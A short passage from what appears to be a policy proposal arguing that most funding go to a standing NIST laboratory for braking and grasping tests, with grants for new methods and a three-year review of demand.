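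The standing laboratory should receive most of the money, because neglected maintenance is the problem that companies and short grants are least likely to solve. It could start with a few million dollars a year for braking and grasping tests at NIST's existing sites. Grants would fund new methods, and public buyers would require a test once a second laboratory had reproduced its results. If few buyers were asking for the results after three years, the government could close the programme and spend the money on field tests.
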